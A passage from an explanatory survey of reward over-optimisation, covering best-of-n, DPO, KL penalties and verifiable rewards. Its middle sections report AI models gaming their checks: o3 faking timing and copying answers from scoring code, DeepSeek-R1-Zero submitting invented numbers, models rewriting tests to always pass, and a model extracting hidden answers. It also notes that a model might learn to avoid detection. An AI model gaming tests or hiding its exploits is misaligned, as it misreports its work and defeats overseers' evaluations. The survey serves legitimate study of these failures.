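Suppose a policy begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training makes it begin all of them that way without changing anything else. The answers are no better or worse, but the KL divergence from the original policy is log 100, or 4.6 nats, the same as for choosing the best of about 270 answers. Reinforcement learning can accumulate many such changes because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, whereas best-of-n only selects among answers the original policy gives.

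Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher. A limit of 10 nats could therefore be too loose for best-of-n and needlessly strict for reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

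### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each comparison, it calculates how much training has changed the log probability of the preferred answer and of the rejected one. If Δ is the first change minus the second, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−cΔ))

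This loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The designer chooses the number c, and a smaller c lets the policy move further from where it started.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of c for each. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

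With all three methods, quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the policy was free to move far from its starting point, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a formula of the best-of-n kind fitted them about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

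Smaller policies over-optimised more, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' result on policy size. This is probably because the policy in these methods also serves as the reward model, with changes in its log probabilities acting as the reward scores. A smaller policy is therefore also a smaller reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models were easier to over-optimise against.

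It may seem odd that over-optimisation can occur when the policy never searches for answers with high scores. The cause is that comparisons leave the probabilities of other answers almost unconstrained. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B 45% each and answer C 10%. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B keep the same probability as each other:

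| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 45% | 10% | lowest |
| Ignores C | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% | lowest |
| Almost always gives C | 1% | 1% | 98% | lowest |

The loss does not penalise the last policy, even if C is nonsense. Contradictory judgements make this example simpler, but Rafailov and colleagues saw the same behaviour with a single consistent comparison. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data and made the compared sequences less likely.

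A version of DPO that corrected for length still over-optimised, so the policies exploited other features too. Ordinary training statistics were also no guide to which policy was best. After accounting for model size, how accurately a policy's implied scores predicted people's choices had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries.

### Whether there is only one peak

A developer who uses best-of-n has to choose n. If true reward has a single peak, they can increase n until the reward starts to fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem to support this. For any bounded true reward, the average either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call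 the peak the hacking threshold.

In one of their examples, x is an answer's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and the answer's true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled to a maximum of 1. True reward peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. A random answer has an average true reward of 0.19. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score raises that average to 0.68 when there are 12 answers to choose from, but the average is only 0.27 with 100 answers and 0.03 with 1,000.

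The theorem is too general, however. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The average of this reward rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 50, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. It changes direction twice even though the reward is bounded and meets the theorem's other conditions.

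A narrower result holds for best-of-n, where the curve can have no more turning points than true reward has when plotted against the proxy percentile. If true reward rises with the percentile up to some point and then falls, as in the x¹²(1 − x) example, the average cannot fall and then recover. Despite the theorem's title, over-optimisation is not inevitable, because a good enough proxy gives steady improvement.

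Khalaf and colleagues also ran a gold-and-proxy experiment. Their gold model was trained on human preferences, and their proxies, each with 44 million weights, were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true reward rose and then fell as n increased, the team could find the best n only by using gold scores for a sample of answers, so a developer without such scores cannot locate the peak from the proxy alone.

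### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of training data changes their curves. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the number of nats. The smaller quantity sets the limit. While K is below log M, more optimisation can bring more true reward. Beyond that, only more data can raise the limit.

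The theory gives an upper and a lower bound on how much optimisation the data can support. The upper bound is about log(2M) nats, enough to select the best of 2M compared answers, but one comparison per answer would not be enough to identify the best one.

For the lower bound, Aouad and colleagues take only √(2M) answers and compare every pair. With M = 5,000 comparisons, this gives a complete ranking of 100 answers. The log of 100 is 4.6, half the log of 10,000, so the lower bound on useful optimisation is about half the upper bound.

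Ten times as much data therefore raises the upper bound by log 10, or 2.3 nats, and the lower bound by half that, about 1.2 nats. In best-of-n, a developer with ten times as many comparisons can usefully choose from about three to ten times as many answers. The gain grows even more slowly: if it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 11%.

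To test the rule, the team used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had a 4-billion-weight policy write 600 answers to each. They paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats).

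For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peak rewards, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The gain therefore grows very slowly with data. The first curve also fit well for larger proxies, and when the team replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights the 8,192 answers by their proxy scores. The team did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

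The square root is much less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit almost as well, at 99.0%. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, log M fit slightly better than √log M (95.4% to 95.1%). The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range because, if they start and end at the same values, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. However, √log M fit better for the larger proxies with clean labels.

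The theory is also less closely connected to the experiment than the good fit suggests. Under the theory, selecting among answers that were absent from the comparisons produces no gain. In the experiment, all the test answers were new, but selection still produced gains because the proxies had learned features that carry over from one answer to another. The theory represents this only indirectly, by letting the same answer suit several prompts. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so they do not test the claim that ten times the data supports 1.2 to 2.3 more nats.

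The experiment is also less informative about what happens after the peak. Aouad and colleagues plot gold reward against n for four amounts of data, but their text reports only the highest reward, not whether reward then fell or levelled off. Their theory does not predict a fall. It sets an upper limit on the gain, and the proxy they construct to approach that limit scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons. These scores are not subject to the optimiser's curse, so further optimisation cannot lower the average true reward. Their warning that too many nats risk over-optimisation therefore rests on earlier experiments such as Gao's, in which proxies systematically overrated some answers.

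### What a gold model can show about human judgement

These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from human judgement. This second gap can be large. On the riddle, Gao's gold model scored "a pothole" higher than "a sponge". By the gold score, choosing from 30,000 answers worked better than choosing from ten, but anyone who knows the riddle would disagree.

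Errors that the proxy shares with the gold model are especially hard to detect. Suppose an answer's gold score is its worth to people plus a bonus or penalty for length that people do not care about. The proxy's score is the gold score plus an error of its own. If worth, length bonus and proxy error are independent and standard normal, the best of 1,000 answers has these averages:

| Measure | Average for the chosen answer |
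|---|---|
| Proxy score | 5.6 |
| Gold score | 3.7 |
| Worth to people | 1.9 |

An experimenter would find that the proxy overstates quality by 1.9, when the true figure is 3.7. If excessive length were harmful, the gold score could keep rising while the answers got worse for people.

Shared errors of this kind are likely, because proxies learn from the gold model's choices and often have a similar design. Reward models also have known biases that are weaker in people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people preferred an improved summary to the original 76.4% of the time when the improved version was shorter. A reward model with 6.7 billion weights preferred it 62.6% of the time.

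A gold model is also more consistent than people. In the same study, the researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, whereas Gao's gold model always gave the same answer to the same question. Aouad and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues added random noise to some labels, which makes the task harder but does not reproduce the errors that people share. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More judgements from the same camera angle would have repeated the human judges' mistake.

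The rise and fall also appeared in the summarisation experiment, which used human judges, so it is not an artefact of using a gold model. Gold models are most useful for comparisons in which the same judge scores every system, such as testing whether a larger proxy or more data delays the fall. They are a poor guide to the n at which a particular product should stop, because that depends on errors the gold model may share. To choose it, a developer would need people to judge answers selected at several values of n.

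Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to manipulate the proxy deliberately, because the models were too weak. They warn that a more capable policy that could work out how its reward model makes mistakes might find high-scoring bad answers much sooner than the curves predict.

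## Objectives checked by tests and programs

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace a learned reward model with an ordinary program. The program compares a final answer with a known one, or runs code on a set of tests, and gives a reward if the result is right. Researchers call this kind of training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

### What a test leaves unchecked

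A checking program takes little compute to run, gives the same answer the same score every time, and has no learned preference for long or confident answers. Policies can still exploit its rewards, because a program that checks only final answers gives a sound proof and a lucky guess the same score, and tests of code cover only the cases that someone included. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the advantages of such programs often lead people to assume that policies cannot exploit them.

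Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and its tests use the pairs (2, 5), (1, 3) and (4, 9). A function that always returns the second number passes all three. Adding the pair (7, 4) would catch it, but nobody can list every case for a large program.

The harm from gaps in the tests depends on how hard the task is. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of producing a program that passes only because of such a gap, and a search stops at the first program that passes.

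| Chance that an attempt is correct | Exploits among passing programs | Searches that return an exploit within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 32% |
| 0.05% | 91% | 39% |

The policy's chance of writing an exploit is the same in every row. On easy tasks the first program to pass is nearly always correct, but on the hardest tasks most passing programs are exploits. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but they don't change the share of passing programs that are correct.

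### Correct solutions that fail

Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

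They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

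OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set, but the true share could be higher because nobody audited the rest in this way.

A model can also pass faulty tests by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

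Faulty tests make the training reward inaccurate. *X-Coder* (2026), which covers training for competitive programming, reports an error rate of 5.27% per test. If the errors were independent and a program had to pass all of 20 tests, a correct program would succeed only 34% of the time. *X-Coder* instead rewards the fraction of tests passed, so a correct program still earns about 95% of the full reward on average. Its training method also compares eight attempts at the same problem, all scored on the same tests, so an error that affects every attempt equally cancels out, but an error that favours a particular wrong program does not.

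### A compiler that memorised its tests

Language models can search for programs by writing a version, testing it and revising it many times. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the test scores from such searches overstate the quality of the programs. Its 30 tasks range from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

The agent received a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. Held-out tests used several features together, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test would use both in one query.

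One agent had to build a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. It wrote 2,900 lines of code around a lookup table of the test inputs. Held-out tests expose this kind of program because their inputs are not in the table.

Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the held-out tests. With Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the two pass rates differed by about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods. The largest difference on tasks of under 10,000 lines was 21 points. On tasks of over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, which means that a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. Searching for longer did not reliably reduce the difference, which grew in several settings.

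Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but ordinary bugs can also cause it. Making features work together is harder than making each work alone, so an honest but careless programmer would have a gap too. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were bugs. The gap is a good measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not of how often an agent exploited them.

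### How often recent models exploit their tests

To count exploits, researchers have to look at what the agent did. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes exploits by the model o3 in tests on software and research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time.

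An earlier version of o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's task collections. The rate was over 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies about 30%, and the model exploited the scoring in every run of one task. On RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring function, which may have prompted it to look for exploits and made them easier to find. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the higher rate.

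METR found these cases by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the records of runs. Each method missed cases that the other caught on the same runs, so the true rates may be much higher.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave thirteen models the same tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs, all of which could be done honestly. One task was to train a model and measure its accuracy. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, found that it required only three numbers and a model file, and submitted invented numbers and an empty file. The benchmark detected this by recalculating the results on hidden data.

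Each task also had a harder version with more data or tighter limits but the same loopholes. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

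The exploit rate rose on the harder versions for all thirteen models. Solving a task without an exploit took a median of 23 tool calls on these versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones, so a shortcut saved more work. When Thaman closed the loopholes, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents could evidently solve most of the tasks without the shortcuts.

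Attempts to exploit the tests do not always succeed. Of 700 programs written by the model trained in *X-Coder*, 60 copied sample answers into the code or returned a guess, but 59 of those 60 failed every hidden test. Exploits therefore added almost nothing to the model's reported score.

### Did training reinforce the exploit?

An agent might exploit a test because training rewarded similar exploits, because it worked out the exploit during the task, or because the instructions did not make clear that the exploit was unacceptable. More than one of these causes can apply to the same run.

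The effect of training is easiest to see when researchers plant a loophole. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompts. The training reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. The experiment was small and preliminary. It shows how quickly training can reinforce an exploit, but because the loophole was planted, it does not show how often ordinary training contains such loopholes.

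How quickly a model learns an exploit depends on how hard the exploit is to find. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) disguised a hint that gave away the answer, for example by writing 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The more steps it took to work out the hint, the longer the model trained before its reward rose.

Exploitation can also disappear for a while and come back. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that scored them. In about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs usually failed the new ones. They then went back to solving the problems. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with ones that always passed, and this soon dominated training. A developer who checked only at step 20 might have thought the problem was gone.

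Boat Race, a much older example of a faulty programmed reward, gives similar results. It is one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. The designers want an agent to complete laps of a track and reward it for entering arrow-marked tiles in the right direction. The agent can collect this reward by stepping on and off one tile. The designers can detect this behaviour with a hidden score based on what they intended.

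Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these environments into text and trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training, the two larger models stepped back and forth, earning a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero.

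The researchers blame a lack of exploration. The models never tried a full lap, so training could not reinforce one, just as the policy in the earlier example could not learn answer C without sampling it. But exploration might not have been enough. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that did complete laps, had a hidden score of 48 but a visible reward of only 24. This was so close to the visible reward for the exploit that training would have done little to favour laps.

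Training can also make exploits more common on tasks outside the training set. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using eight settings. In a customer-service job, the model could avoid low ratings by sending the rating link only to friendly customers. In a coding task, one test expected a wrong answer, so a program could pass every test only by giving that answer.

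The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% of its original value. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the large amount of mathematics and coding in the models' training. Part of the rise reflects greater ability, because some of the original models could not get far enough in a task to exploit it.

The comparison cannot show whether training had rewarded exploits or had only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. However, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement about its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which attributed the model's habit of writing code for particular tests partly to training that had rewarded this. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also found exploits on programming problems outside the training set. The highest rate on LeetCode problems came from one model after reinforcement learning, with exploits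 in 14% of the programs that passed the visible tests. All the models had higher rates on HumanEval, an easier set of problems.

A model that learns to exploit its coding environment may also start to behave worse in other ways. Thaman summarises a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who examined production training. A model that had learned such exploits also behaved deceptively and in ways that resembled sabotage in some evaluations. Certain changes to the training reduced these effects.

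### Did the model find it by reasoning?

Many exploits depend on details that a model can learn only during the task, such as where a particular scoring program keeps its answers. Training could teach a model to look for these details, but the model still has to find them. In Thaman's benchmark, models whose reasoning was visible explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually describing the shortcut as an efficient way to finish. In one run, o3 listed the files in its folder, found an index containing the answers, and copied them instead of searching a 50-megabyte log.

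If run-time reasoning were the main cause, more of it should make exploits more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at low and high reasoning effort. All six exploited more overall at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced exploitation. The two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with reasoning turned off. More reasoning gives a model more chances both to find a loophole and to notice that using it would be wrong.

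In Boat Race, more effort seemed to help GPT-5-mini. Its hidden score was 12.7 at medium effort and 21.2 at high, though Çağatan and Zhao treat the two scores as comparable. Both were far below the 48 scored by the model that completed laps.

### Were the instructions unclear?

Some apparent cheating may be a misunderstanding. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, exploits were far more common on ambiguous problems, but only 9 of the 154 problems were ambiguous.

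Models sometimes exploit a test even when they can tell that the user would object. After o3 proposed the graphics-processor exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently judged that its exploits did follow the user's intention.

METR also added instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that mattered in the real world, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of the 20 runs.

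More specific instructions work better. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models exactly which exploit to avoid, the rate of exploitation fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. It fell almost to zero in a sales task where models could reach a quota by recording invalid sales, but much less in the coding tasks with a wrong test. Developers would find this hard to do in practice because they rarely know every exploit in advance.

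A higher score after better instructions does not necessarily show that the model had been cheating. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained model that the goal of Boat Race was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22 and its visible reward rose from −20 to 7. They describe the earlier behaviour as an exploit, but a policy that scores −20 on the visible reward is not exploiting it. The instruction probably just made the task clearer to the model.

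### More capable models

A more capable model can find more loopholes, but it can also solve more tasks honestly. In Thaman's benchmark, OpenAI's o3 solved more tasks than GPT-4o and exploited them thirteen times as often. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks and had no detected exploits on the standard versions. How often a model exploits tasks seems to depend more on how developers train it than on how capable it is.

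*EvilGenie* also found that Anthropic's reasoning models exploited less as they became more capable, while o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates of exploitation on ambiguous problems. It could not rule out that exploitation had only moved to harder tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 1.2% on Thaman's harder versions is consistent with that possibility.

Making a model larger does not remove a fault in the reward. In Absent Supervisor, another gridworld, the agent can take a forbidden shortcut without a visible penalty when no supervisor is present. After training, the most successful models with 7 billion weights had a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. At 14 billion weights, the figures rose to about 40 and 25, but the difference was still about 15. The larger model's run ended before training had fully converged.

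### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Exploits can make it hard to measure what a model can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed as cheating. In one run, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

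The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts a cheating run as a failure, which assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. That may be too harsh, since the agents in Thaman's benchmark solved almost as many tasks once the loopholes were removed. Counting a cheating run as a success assumes that finding the exploit shows the same ability as solving the task honestly. Discarding cheating runs avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

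METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR also warns that a later model that visibly misbehaves much less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

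## Ways to limit how hard an objective is optimised

Designers who cannot remove every fault from an objective can still limit how far a search exploits them. They can stop the search earlier, penalise it for moving away from familiar behaviour, choose at random among good candidates, or lower scores that look unreliable.

### Early stopping

Early stopping shortens the search without changing anything else about it. It is easy to implement and prevents any damage that later steps would have done. However, the proxy keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall, so the designer needs another measure to know when to stop.

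Stopping too late can greatly reduce the true reward. In the planted-loophole experiment by Deng and colleagues, it had fallen by more than half from its peak after one pass through the data. Stopping too soon gives up improvements that further optimisation of the proxy would have produced.

### What a KL penalty does

Developers who train language models on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with. The policy π then maximises

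average of R(y) − β × KL(π from π₀)

where R(y) is the reward for output y, π₀ is the starting policy (often called the base policy), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

At the optimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every output. Rearranging gives the formula.

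Suppose the base policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 3. Under the penalty, the odds of the better answer grow by a factor of e^(2/β). Its probability rises to 23% with β = 2, 45% with β = 1, and 86% with β = 0.5. An output that the base policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update of beliefs. The base policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In this interpretation, the penalty is part of the definition of the target, and the goal of training is to get as close to that target as the network allows.

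When rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β gains σ²/β in expected reward and diverges from the original policy by K = σ²/(2β²) nats. This gain equals σ√(2K), the most that any method can achieve with K nats, but it is a gain in proxy reward and not necessarily in the true objective.

Gao and colleagues tested whether this efficiency helps with a flawed reward model. They trained policies with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion weights each. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It only made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the training early would have. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.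 PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

### One very high score can defeat the penalty

The formula depends on the size of a score, whereas best-of-n depends only on its rank, so the penalty is more vulnerable to a few extreme errors. One example is the earlier policy, whose outputs have accurate, standard normal scores, except for one in 1,000 that scores 10 and is worth −1.

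| Penalty strength β | Chance of a faulty output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.86 |

The penalised policy reaches a true value of only 0.34 at its best setting, while the best of 100 outputs is worth 2.2. Capping every score at 3 before training raises the policy's best result to about 2.0. The cap makes the very best outputs harder to tell apart, but that loss is small here.

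Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about errors with heavy tails. A tail is heavy if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with the power-law errors described earlier. With such errors, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the base policy. If true values have a light tail, these policies can end up no better than the base policy, an outcome the researchers call catastrophic Goodhart.

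Suppose an answer's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. If a policy raised the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, its average score would rise by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original policy. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 would also raise the average score by about 15, but with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If errors were standard normal, raising the average error by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

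The formula for the optimal policy also fails in this case because the weights e^(R/β) have an infinite average under the base policy, so no rescaling can make them add up to one. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also prove a favourable result. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

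To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. They then searched directly for strings with very high rewards. Producing the best string 1% of the time would have been a very poor exploit, since it required 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

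This is encouraging evidence about those two models, but it concerns the tail of the reward rather than the tail of the error. The researchers think a light tail in one strongly suggests a light tail in the other. Independence is the less plausible assumption, and they say it doesn't seem to hold in practice. In the table, the penalty does badly even though the faulty outputs have bounded errors, because all the errors belong to poor outputs.

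### Staying close to an imitator

A KL penalty can keep a policy close only to the base policy. A language model's base policy is a network trained to predict human text, so it imitates people imperfectly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy's closeness to an imitator may be weak evidence that it is close to the people being imitated.

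Part of the problem is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Suppose a person never takes some dangerous action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule it out. A policy that matches the imitator, and so takes the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that combines every computable explanation of the person's behaviour, giving shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the data, another behaves identically until some new event happens, then switches to maximising reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second program gets at least a millionth of the first one's weight. Past data cannot distinguish the two programs, because the event has not happened yet. A policy that waits for the event and then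 switches incurs a one-off penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long it goes on maximising reward.

More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never occurred before keep turning up. The theorem uses an idealised imitator that nobody could build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether part of the argument applies to a real one.

In one experiment, researchers used Mixtral, an open language model, to play both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded. They first tried the usual penalty on each token, but it had little effect once the teacher found a high-reward strategy. When they made the penalty strong enough to prevent this, the teacher did not learn at all. So they built a network that could not exceed a fixed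 KL budget for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and each counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget to start this pattern but little to continue it, because after several empty turns a model predicts another. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the untrained teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of cases, and better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

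A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base policy produces it once in 22,000 conversations. Longer conversations lowered the divergence per token but did not make silence rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats they made it more common. Developers who track only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour.

Sentiment was a crude reward, chosen because nobody would want it maximised, and the harm was slight. But the experiment shows that a tight limit can still allow behaviour that people would very rarely produce.

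Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 10%, 5% and 0%, the action gets 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the set contains the true model of the person, any policy that stays within a given KL budget of this base also stays within that budget of the person.

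The guarantee is much better, but nobody knows how to compute such a base policy for a large network, so the researchers could not test the method. It also needs people to answer requests for help, although these become rare over time. A system that avoids anything people might never do also loses some of the benefit of exceeding human ability, which Cohen and colleagues accept for the sake of safety.

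### Comparing where policies end up

A penalty on actions can also be small when their consequences are large. Suppose a robot spends 1,000 steps in a building, and its first step decides which of two rooms it enters. The base policy chooses the laboratory 1% of the time, and training changes this to 100%. The KL divergence is 4.6 nats in total, or only 0.0046 per step, but the share of time the robot spends in the laboratory rises from 1% to nearly 100%.

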